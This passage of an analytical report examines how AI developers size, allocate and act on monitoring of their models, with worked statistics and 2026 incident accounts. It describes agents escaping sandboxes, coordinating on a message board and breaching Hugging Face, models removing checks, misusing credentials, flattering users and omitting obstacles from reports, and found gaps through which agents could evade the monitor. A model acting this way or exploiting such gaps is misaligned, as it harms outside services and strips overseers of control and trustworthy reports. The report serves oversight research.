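This makes spending a poor measure of how careful a developer is. Suppose a similar improvement lowered k in the earlier example from $1m to $0.25m. The best budget would fall from about $2.5m to just under $1m, while the share of incidents detected in time would rise from 92% to 98%. A ranking by safety spending could place the company lower even though its monitoring had improved. For the same reason, requiring developers to use a fixed percentage of their computing power for monitoring would give them no reason to look for more efficient methods.

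Any developer can reduce its overhead to 1% by using a weaker filter that misses more, or by applying a good filter to less of its traffic. The overhead figure therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the filter's recall and false-positive rate.

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 1% are hard to compare directly because the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's misuse filter checks conversations between a user and a model. OpenAI's internal monitoring also examines an agent's tool use, reasoning and full sequence of actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. It already combines detectors that use little compute and run all the time with investigators that use more, which is the main way Anthropic's redesign reduced compute, so its overhead may have less room to fall. On the other hand, OpenAI gave the estimate while it was still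 expanding the system, and Anthropic's first filter also had a high overhead.

### How much of the work is monitored

Developers publish more about how much they monitor than about what it costs. The most precise coverage figure comes from OpenAI, which claimed in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor in OpenAI's standard coding setups receives the full conversation, including the model's reasoning and tool outputs. People see only the interactions that appear problematic.

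Coding was only one part of the company's work with models. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk workloads, and had not monitored all inference and training with tools. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. The agents did this during an internal cybersecurity test, so the 99.9% figure did not cover their work.

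OpenAI has since widened its monitoring coverage, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported on 30 October. The table compares OpenAI's successive claims with Anthropic's.

| Company and date | Stated coverage | Work to which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | More than 99.9% | Internal coding traffic |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | All (a requirement) | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all inference with tools by Astra |
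| Anthropic, August 2026 | 100% | Agents' actions on its most-used internal platform |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | All | Reinforcement learning and evaluations, for models at least as capable as Astra; internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | "Most" | Workloads of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |

OpenAI's statements from August and October are hard to compare because the first describes what the company required and the second describes what its monitors covered. In August, a requirement for complete coverage of training and evaluations with tools applied to models of about Sol's ability, but in October OpenAI promised complete coverage of training and evaluations only for models at Astra's level. Models of about Sol's ability presumably belong in the last row of the table, where "most" could mean 60% or 99%. The October statement also mentions selected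 external deployments but doesn't specify how much customer traffic they include.

Monitoring a high percentage of traffic can still miss a large share of the faults, because real gaps in coverage are not random, unlike the half that the coding company left unread. OpenAI's unmonitored 0.1% consisted mainly of custom and local setups, where faults may be more common than in standard ones. If they were a hundred times as common, that 0.1% of the traffic would contain about 9% of all the faults. OpenAI has not published fault rates for either group, and it would struggle to measure the rate in traffic it does not monitor.

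Agents may also be able to evade a monitor that is meant to cover them. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The finding does not show that any agent had used this method.

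Anthropic's 100% also covers only one internal platform, and excludes the company's other internal platforms and its customers. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents work on the platform at any time and that a monitor checks each of their actions before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In a sample of more than a billion decisions from August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total.

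That number is little help in judging how well the monitor works. Suppose 20,000 of the blocked actions were harmful. Recall was 80% if the agents attempted 25,000 harmful actions in all, but only 10% if they attempted 200,000. Anthropic would report the same coverage and number of blocks in both cases.

OpenAI simulated the Hugging Face incident and found that its expanded detection system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment. In the real incident, more than 30 hours then passed before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the early alert would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service. That would matter a great deal because d(m) in the formula counts only incidents the company detects in time to act. But OpenAI ran the simulation after it knew how the attack had unfolded,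 and a monitor may do better on a known attack than on a new one.

A second incident, in September, was a harder test because it was real. A model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The company says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. One success is not enough to establish how often the monitors catch such breaches.

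## Dividing a fixed budget between cases

A developer with a fixed monitoring budget still has to decide which cases to spend it on. The simplest method is to check a random sample. Anthropic checked part of its traffic only by sampling one transcript in 500 (0.2%), according to the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI (2026), which cites the company's August 2026 risk report. That traffic included incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

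### What a random sample can miss

If a fault affects 100 transcripts, a 0.2% sample has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of including none of them. The fault would have to affect about 1,500 transcripts for the company to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one. If the monitor recognises only 80% of the faulty transcripts it reads, the fault would have to affect about 1,870 for the same chance of detecting one.

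A small sample is even more likely to miss faulty actions when they are clustered in a few transcripts. This can happen because an agent that goes wrong may repeat the same mistake many times in one session. If 100 faulty actions all occur in two transcripts, a 0.2% sample of transcripts misses both 99.6% of the time.

A sample with no faults still limits how high the fault rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no faults in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So n clean cases put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to the hypothetical coding company, whose agent does a million tasks a day, assuming that an engineer spends five minutes on each check.

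| Random checks, all clean | Fault rate is probably below | Faults that could remain per million tasks | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 | 167 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 250,000 |

The top row shows what the company gets from a 0.2% sample each day. The example had 100 faults a day, so a sample could easily contain none, and the company would learn little from that. A second model could read all three million records far more cheaply than engineers could, but the rule holds only if the checker recognises every fault it sees. With 80% recall, the limit rises to 3.75/n, and if the model can't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, the company learns nothing about that kind from a clean sample.

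The company could also build up its sample over time, at 2,000 checks a day for 15 days, but by then its users, their tasks or the model itself may have changed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that, with data from real use, rare failures may take a long time to detect and changing workloads make it harder to compare models.

A sample also reveals nothing about traffic that could not have been included in it. According to a separate Diario TI (2026) report, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found that about 10% of the traffic that was supposed to be monitored from its coding agent, Codex, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. No number of clean cases sampled from the other 90% would have shown whether this traffic was also clean.

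The accuracy of an estimated fault rate depends on the number of cases checked and hardly on the fraction. Two thousand random transcripts give about as good an estimate for a billion transcripts as for a million. A 0.2% sample of very heavy traffic can therefore measure the rate of a common fault well, but it will still catch only 0.2% of the faults.

### Checking some groups more than others

Companies usually know that some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose that 99% of the coding company's tasks are routine and 0.01% of those contain a fault. The other 1% are privileged, meaning the agent can delete databases or read passwords, and 1% of those contain a fault. A million tasks then include 99 faults in routine tasks and 100 in privileged ones.

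The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for dividing a sample between groups in 1934. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to

N × σ / √c

where N is the group's size, c is the cost of one check, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much cases in the group differ from one another. For a fault that is either present or absent, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fault rate. It is close to zero when nearly all cases are alike.

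The rule comes from comparing how much one more check in each group would reduce the variance of the overall estimate. With n checks, a group adds N²σ²/n to that variance. One more check reduces this by about N²σ²/n², or N²σ²/(n²c) per dollar. If the reduction per dollar differed between groups, the company could improve its estimate by moving money to the group where it was higher. The best division therefore makes it equal in every group, which requires n to be proportional to Nσ/√c.

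Suppose checks cost the same in both groups. The routine group's score is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, and the privileged group's is 0.01 × 0.0995, or about 0.001. About 91% of checks should therefore go to routine tasks. The routine group is so large that even a small error in its estimated fault rate affects the total. Privileged tasks get the other 9% of checks, which is nine times their share of the traffic.

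That division is best for estimating the number of faults. If the company wants to estimate total harm instead, and a privileged fault does 1,000 times as much harm as a routine one, the company has to multiply σ for the privileged group by 1,000. About 99% of checks should then go to privileged tasks. The table shows what 10,000 checks would find under different aims if the checker recognised every fault.

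| How the company chooses its checks | Routine tasks checked | Privileged tasks checked | Faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9,900 | 100 | 2 |
| To estimate the number of faults | 9,087 | 913 | 10 |
| To estimate total harm | 99 | 9,901 | 99 |
| To find as many faults as possible | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |

With Neyman's rule, a company can estimate the number of faults as precisely as with random sampling while making about 40% fewer checks. The allocations in the bottom two rows find almost the same number of faults, but a company that never checked routine tasks would not notice if their fault rate rose tenfold, to nearly 1,000 faults a day. Even 99 checks would be far too few to detect the increase quickly.

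Cost affects the split less than one might expect, because the split depends only on the square root of cost. If a privileged check took four times as long, privileged checks in the second row would fall from 9% to 5% of all checks, but their share of the money would rise to 17%.

However, the rule requires the fault rates, which the checks are meant to find out. If the company has never seen a routine fault and enters a rate of zero, the rule assigns no checks to routine tasks and the company never discovers its mistake. It can avoid this by entering the highest rate that is still plausible. After 1,000 clean routine checks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. At that rate, with privileged faults still weighted 1,000 times as heavily, routine tasks receive about 5% of the checks instead of 1%. As clean results accumulate, the limit falls and checks move back to privileged tasks.

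### Learning where to check

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method built on the same idea. The method is for a company that uses a language model to make many cheap predictions, such as how customers will answer each question in a survey, and pays people for real answers, which it uses to correct the predictions. The company can afford only a limited number of human answers and does not know in advance which questions the model is unreliable on.

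For each question, the method multiplies the model's predictions by a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring the model, and subtracts the result from the human answers. The variance of these differences is the question's difficulty, A. It is low if people mostly agree or if the model predicts their disagreements well. If the company knew every question's difficulty, it would collect human answers to each in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is the question's importance and c is the cost of an answer.

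This is Neyman's rule again, but the importance weight is now under the square root because it multiplies the squared error. A company has to be clear about whether its weight multiplies the harm or the squared error. In the coding example, multiplying harm by 1,000 multiplies the squared error by a million, which gives privileged tasks 99% of the checks. Setting w to 1,000 for those tasks would have given them 76%.

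Since the difficulties are unknown, the method estimates them from the answers collected so far and adds a margin for uncertainty, which is wider for questions with few answers. It then buys the next answer for the question with the highest estimated gain per dollar. A question that looks easy after a few answers therefore gets more of them before the method moves on to other questions. Ye and colleagues prove, for one version of the method, that the extra error from not knowing the difficulties shrinks in proportion to (ln B)/B², where B is the budget. The estimation error itself shrinks only as 1/B, so for a large budget the extra error is negligible by comparison.

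The proof and the tests assume that the answers to each question are independent draws from a stable population, and that the model's predictions cover the same population. They treat the average of the human answers as the truth, although individual answers are noisy. They also assume that the company knows how important each question is and what each answer costs.

In a simulation with 2,000 human answers, the method's allocation scored 3.4% worse than the best possible one, while an equal split between questions scored 36.4% worse. Across the simulations, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer answers. The saving was much smaller on real data from a 68-question survey of more than 2,000 people. The method needed at most 4.5% fewer answers than an equal split, and at most 6.9% fewer than the traditional equal split without AI predictions.

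The saving was small partly because the questions did not differ enough. The hardest was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, but the number of answers should scale with the square root of difficulty, so the hardest needed only about three times as many. When Ye and colleagues constructed scenarios in which importance, cost and difficulty all varied, the method's error was up to 40% lower than that of an equal split.

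A developer checking its models might gain more than the survey did, because the stakes differ more between groups. In the coding example, the fault rate varies a hundredfold and the harm a thousandfold. But rare faults take much longer to learn about. A few dozen answers give a rough idea of how much people disagree on a survey question, whereas the coding company has to check about 10,000 routine tasks to expect a single fault. It is also less safe to assume that draws are independent when an agent may behave differently if checked.

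### Whether the review budget is large enough

Some quality targets are out of reach however a company divides its checks. *Minimal Oversight* gives a formula for the smallest share of an agent's work that reviewers must read. If the agent succeeds in a share σ of cases without help, the target is p, and reviewers catch and fix a share c of the faults in what they read, that minimum is

(p − σ) / ((1 − σ)c)

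In the paper's example, the agent succeeds 55% of the time, the target is 80%, and reviewers catch 65% of the faults in the work they read. Review must therefore cut the share of faulty outputs from 45% to 20%, which means removing 56% of the faults. The share removed is coverage (the share of work read) times recall (the share of faults caught in that work), so reviewers must read at least 85% of the work. If the target required removing 70% of the faults, even reading everything would not be enough.

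In most deployments, allocating the work differently can get around this limit, although the paper treats it as fixed. The paper's formula uses a single success rate for all outputs. In the example with routine and privileged tasks, reviewers with 80% recall who read only the privileged 1% would catch about 40% of all faults. They would have to read a random half of the traffic to catch as many. The formula is right when reviewers can't tell in advance which cases are more likely to be faulty.

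*Minimal Oversight* also has its own rule, which divides supervision between types of task in proportion to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), where σ is the agent's success rate. The square root is the same standard deviation as in Neyman's rule. The extra σ shifts supervision away from tasks at which the agent usually fails, on the grounds that review achieves little when most of the work needs redoing. Supervision is highest where the agent succeeds 75% of the time and falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%, because reviewers would rarely find anything to fix.

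This rule is a poor guide for a developer worried about serious harm because it ignores how bad a fault is. It would give privileged tasks, which succeed 99% of the time, about ten times the weight of routine tasks, which succeed 99.99% of the time, whether the typical fault was a misspelled comment or a deleted database.

The paper's most practical point is that, to divide its checks well, a company needs a record of what its agent did before anyone corrected it. Suppose an agent succeeds two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its faults. The finished work is then right 90% of the time, so a company that logs only finished work will rate the agent 35% too highly. The paper calls this masking. The company may then move reviewers elsewhere without realizing that the agent seemed reliable because of them. Even a record of uncorrected work is incomplete if safeguards stop an action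 partway. OpenAI notes that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them.

The evidence for these rules comes from mathematical derivation, synthetic simulations and one workflow that the paper calls semi-real. It remains unknown how much a company would save by following the rules in a real deployment.

### Passing cases from cheap checks to expensive ones

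Dividing traffic into groups helps only to the extent that the groups predict faults. A cascade sorts individual cases instead. A cheap detector examines every case and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive detector, which may pass some of those to a third.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, describes two systems with the same basic design, Anthropic's redesigned misuse filter and one from Google DeepMind. Both start with probes, small classifiers that read patterns in a model's internal activity, and then use a language model to examine the cases the probes flag. Anthropic's system reads the user's request and the model's answer, while DeepMind's reads only the request. DeepMind tested its version on cyberattacks, a harder problem, and found that known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of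 the time with every method it tried.

Those systems look for users trying to misuse a model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for detecting misbehaviour by the model itself. The table lists its layers, with details from NDTV Profit.

| Layer | How it checks | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Monitored traffic, except frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic |
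| 1 | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Cases flagged by the probes, a random 5% of the rest, and all the traffic that skips the probes |
| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs events and can run code to examine evidence | Cases flagged by layer 1 |
| 3 | An automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and earlier incidents | Cases from sensitive work that layer 2 considers serious |
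| People | Security and training staff review the evidence and respond | Alerts from layer 3, or from layer 2 where there is no layer 3 |

OpenAI combines grouping with sorting. It sends all cases from frontier training and internal coding directly to the model reviewer, which spends more on each case, and uses probes to select which other cases to send. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms, which is sensible at this stage because a false alarm uses only some computing power.

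A cascade also changes what a coverage figure means. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. For work that goes through the probes, this can mean a small classifier examined everything and a capable model read only a fraction.

Using probes to choose which cases a model reviewer reads can save a lot. Suppose a probe costs one unit per case and the reviewer costs 100. Having the reviewer read a million cases would cost 100 million units. If probes examine every case and the reviewer reads only the 1% they flag, each step costs a million units. Also sending the reviewer a random 5% of the unflagged cases adds nearly five million, more than twice the cost of the other two steps combined. The total of about seven million is still 93% below the cost of having the reviewer read everything.

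The random sample is an inefficient way to catch faults. If the million cases include ten faults and the probes flag nine, the sample has a one in 20 chance of including the tenth. The sample is useful mainly for measuring how well the probes work. According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends the extra cases because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Suppose that over 100 days the reviewer finds five faults in the random 5%. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 100 faults that the probes missed. Because five is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 30 to 230. If the reviewer finds none, then by the rule of three the probes probably missed fewer than 60. Without the random sample, the company would have no data on unflagged cases and could easily conclude that faults were rare when the probes were failing to detect them.

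The estimate includes only faults that the reviewer can recognise, so it misses anything that gets past both layers. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 that METR examined, for example, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, Diario TI reports. The model's justifications may have led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. A developer that relied on such a monitor to find what its probes missed would overrate the probes.

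Each layer can also miss real faults. If three successive layers each pass on 90% of the real faults they receive, people see only 73% of those that entered the cascade. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but its October post gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its system.

### Searching for faults too rare to sample

A developer can spend part of its budget trying to provoke faults instead of waiting for them. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents considerable computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, sees how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. According to *How we measure alignment*, auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

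Audits like these can find a fault that would take millions of random checks to encounter. Because the auditor deliberately makes the fault more likely, the results can't supply the fault rates used in Neyman's rule. Audits can still improve how a budget is divided by identifying a type of task that deserves its own group, and they provide known faults for testing each layer of a cascade.

OpenAI also uses a method called LASER, described briefly on its research blog, which combines cheap, simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. As with auditing, the chosen cases are unrepresentative by design, so OpenAI still needs a random sample to estimate the overall fault rate.

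### How much people can review

Human attention is usually the scarcest part of the budget. If a million cases contain ten faults, even a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags about 1,000 harmless cases along with nine of the faults. Reviewing all the flagged cases at five minutes each takes about 84 hours.

Another automated stage that dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real faults would leave about eight real faults and ten false alarms. Reviewing those would take an hour and a half, but roughly one more fault would be missed. The company would even have time to spend an hour on each case. In practice, the extra stage would probably dismiss fewer false alarms, because the harmless cases that reach it already looked suspicious to the first monitor.

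An automated monitor can leave few cases for people to review. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that in its first five months OpenAI's internal monitor analysed tens of millions of coding sessions and produced about 1,000 alerts that needed human review, or about seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level of severity. A small team could easily handle this many alerts, but the count is a poor guide to how many faults the monitor missed.

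By October, false alarms were limiting when OpenAI could call on its staff. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people during working hours. OpenAI has switched off pages for internal Codex traffic, even for serious alerts, although this traffic gets the more expensive model reviewer from the start. When customers use its most capable models, OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the system supports it, the monitor can pause the conversation and ask the user to review it. The user may know the task better than OpenAI's reviewers but has less experience of misbehaving models.

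Even accurate flags need different responses. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks and found that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no sign of hostile intent. An overeager agent can still delete a database, so a reviewer can't dismiss a case just because it shows no hostile intent. OpenAI divides the work by consequence, with security investigators looking for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent escaping its restricted environment, and alignment investigators collecting behaviour worth studying later. This keeps cases that can wait from taking up the on-call staff's attention.

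## Paying for correction as well as detection

The cost-based argument assumes that detection leads to correction. In the budget formula, detecting a fault saves money only through r, the share of the harm that correction prevents. In practice, the correction may come weeks late or fix only part of the fault.

### Five ways to correct a model

Restricting access is usually fastest. The company takes away the permission that the model is misusing, or lets fewer people use the model, and the change can take effect within minutes. This doesn't fix the model, so the harm may return when the company restores access.

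Rolling back to an earlier version removes any fault introduced by the latest update, but it also removes the update's improvements. It does not fix faults that the earlier version shares.

Changing a model's instructions or filters takes hours or days, costs little, and can achieve a lot. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI already had both, but had left safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

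Retraining can change the tendency behind a fault, but it usually takes weeks, and the new version may have faults of its own. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI admitting that two new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the models' resistance to jailbreaks had weakened, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

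Withdrawing a model stops all the harm it does, but also all its useful work. The New Republic reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

A company can combine these remedies. Suppose the coding company discovers that its agent has begun copying passwords to public places, which does $100,000 of harm a day. The agent earns $60,000 a day, and a retrained version will be ready in 30 days. The table compares what the company could do in the meantime.

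| Interim measure | Takes effect | Harm prevented from then on | Earnings lost per day | Total cost over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% | $0 | $3.0m |
| Withdraw the agent | At once | 100% | $60,000 | $1.8m |
| Change its instructions | After a day | 70% | $0 | $0.97m |
| Remove its access to passwords | At once | 95% | $15,000 | $0.60m |
| Roll back to the previous version | After a day | 100%, if the fault is new | $5,000 | $0.25m |

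Rolling back is cheapest if the fault came with the last update. If the previous version has the same fault and nobody notices, the total cost is $3.1m, which is more than doing nothing would cost. The company therefore needs to find out where the fault came from, which takes time. Meanwhile, it can limit the harm by removing the model's access to passwords. If it does this for the first day and then rolls back, the total cost falls to about $165,000.

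### When to retrain

Some models get worse gradually because the world changes around them. A coding agent, for example, becomes less useful as programmers adopt tools that did not exist when it was trained. Suppose the losses are zero just after retraining and then grow by a dollars a day each day. After t days the company is losing at dollars a day, so over an interval of T days it loses aT²/2. If retraining costs K, the average daily cost is

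aT/2 + K/T

One more day of waiting raises the first term by a/2 and lowers the second by about K/T². The cost is lowest where these are equal, which gives

T* = √(2K/a)

With K at $500,000 and a at $1,000, the best interval is about 32 days, and the average cost is about $31,600 a day. Half of that cost comes from retraining and half from the model's decline. Waiting twice as long raises the average cost by only 25%, so the interval can be approximate.

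The hard part is estimating a. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2024), in *Cost-aware retraining for machine learning*, present an algorithm that retrains a model when incoming data and queries suggest that keeping it would cost more than replacing it. On real datasets, the algorithm was more accurate than methods that retrain whenever the data seem to have changed, and it retrained less often. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, consider a company that has retrained only a few times and so has little data on retraining. Their method forecasts the model's performance, with a margin for uncertainty, and outperformed existing methods on seven datasets. Both studies deal with predictive models, whose mistakes a company can count once it learns the right answers, but it can't easily count how often a coding agent falsely claims to have run its tests.

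The rule works poorly for sudden misconduct. If a fault that does $100,000 of harm a day appears at a random point in a 32-day cycle, a company that waits for its next scheduled retraining suffers an average of 16 days of harm, or $1.6m. Retraining immediately would pay for itself at any point in the cycle if it prevented five days of harm, and restricting access would be even quicker.

Retraining can also cause sudden faults. If each new version has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that costs $10m, the expected cost of each retraining rises by $500,000. This doubles K in the example and lengthens the best interval to about 45 days.

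### Two faults that users noticed first

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

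Users' complaints and internal signals made the problem clear within two days. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback also removed the update's improvements, and OpenAI didn't say how much money the correction cost. It believed the update had given too much weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

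*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find such faults from users' reactions. OpenAI used reasoning models to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The method is less promising for detecting flattery, because many users enjoy it.

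Anthropic took much longer to correct a different kind of fault. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but an unrelated change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other made the software choose words badly.

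Users complained, but Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations. Anthropic rolled back the changes behind the later bugs between 2 and 12 September. It began fixing the routing bug on 4 September, a month after the bug first appeared. By then about 30% of the users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

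The difference was mostly in diagnosis. OpenAI could trace its fault to one recent update and undo it. Anthropic's three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so its engineers had to work out what to undo.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had seen some of the misconduct behind the Hugging Face incident weeks before the attack, and had already made one fix. The agents involved mostly ran on an internal research model and were supposed to work alone, without internet access. They got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a service that let them download software packages.

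| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out Artifactory, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the message board; agents build a new one and get back onto the internet |
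| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

About 1,200 agents worked together on the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. They treated the outage as a security problem, closed the route they had found, and let the evaluations resume.

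In this case, detection did not lead to correction. More than six weeks before the attack, someone at OpenAI had seen what the agents were doing, but the information did not reach the people who could stop them. Better detection would not have helped unless OpenAI had also changed who received the warning and what they had to do about it.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

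### How quickly people can respond

In OpenAI's replay of the attack, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and over 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation of this reconstruction. OpenAI had also used hindsight during its investigation to improve a monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved.

Under the new rule, a pause would have come about an hour after the escape, but only if someone was on call. OpenAI sends most alerts from outside frontier training during working hours, and the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday. An alert held from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday is delayed by 63 hours, twice the margin in the replay.

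A monitor can also run too late. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents, as it stood in July, ran only when an agent handed control back to the user. An agent that kept working could delay the check indefinitely.

The September escape happened during frontier training, so the alert could go out without delay. Business Today reports that it came within 15 minutes and that human review began three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

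OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often alerts are real. If a mistaken pause costs $20,000 and a prompt pause in a real incident prevents $10m of harm, automatic pausing pays if at least one alert in about 500 is real.

The legal deadlines for reporting are much longer. The New Republic reports that California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that starting in 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. The agents went from a new message board to Hugging Face's servers in about three days. Reports on that schedule can help others prepare for a similar attack but would rarely help anyone stop one in progress.

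### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also quarantined the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the research model mainly responsible. Later it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

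Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI did so partly because of the incident and partly because it had concluded that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting for tighter security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

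The September escape led to another pause, which lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause covered frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, both of which resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting.

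One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so users remained unprotected for months.

OpenAI has not said how much its pauses cost. For scale, Anthropic's computing power for training, research and internal use cost about $33m a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, leaving a tenth of it idle for 11 days would waste about $36m. A company can avoid some of this waste by giving the computers other work. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. The delay to new models may cost more, but it is harder to estimate.

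### Automated repair

Retraining would be a more practical remedy if it needed fewer skilled people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an AI agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the idea on a wider range of faults.

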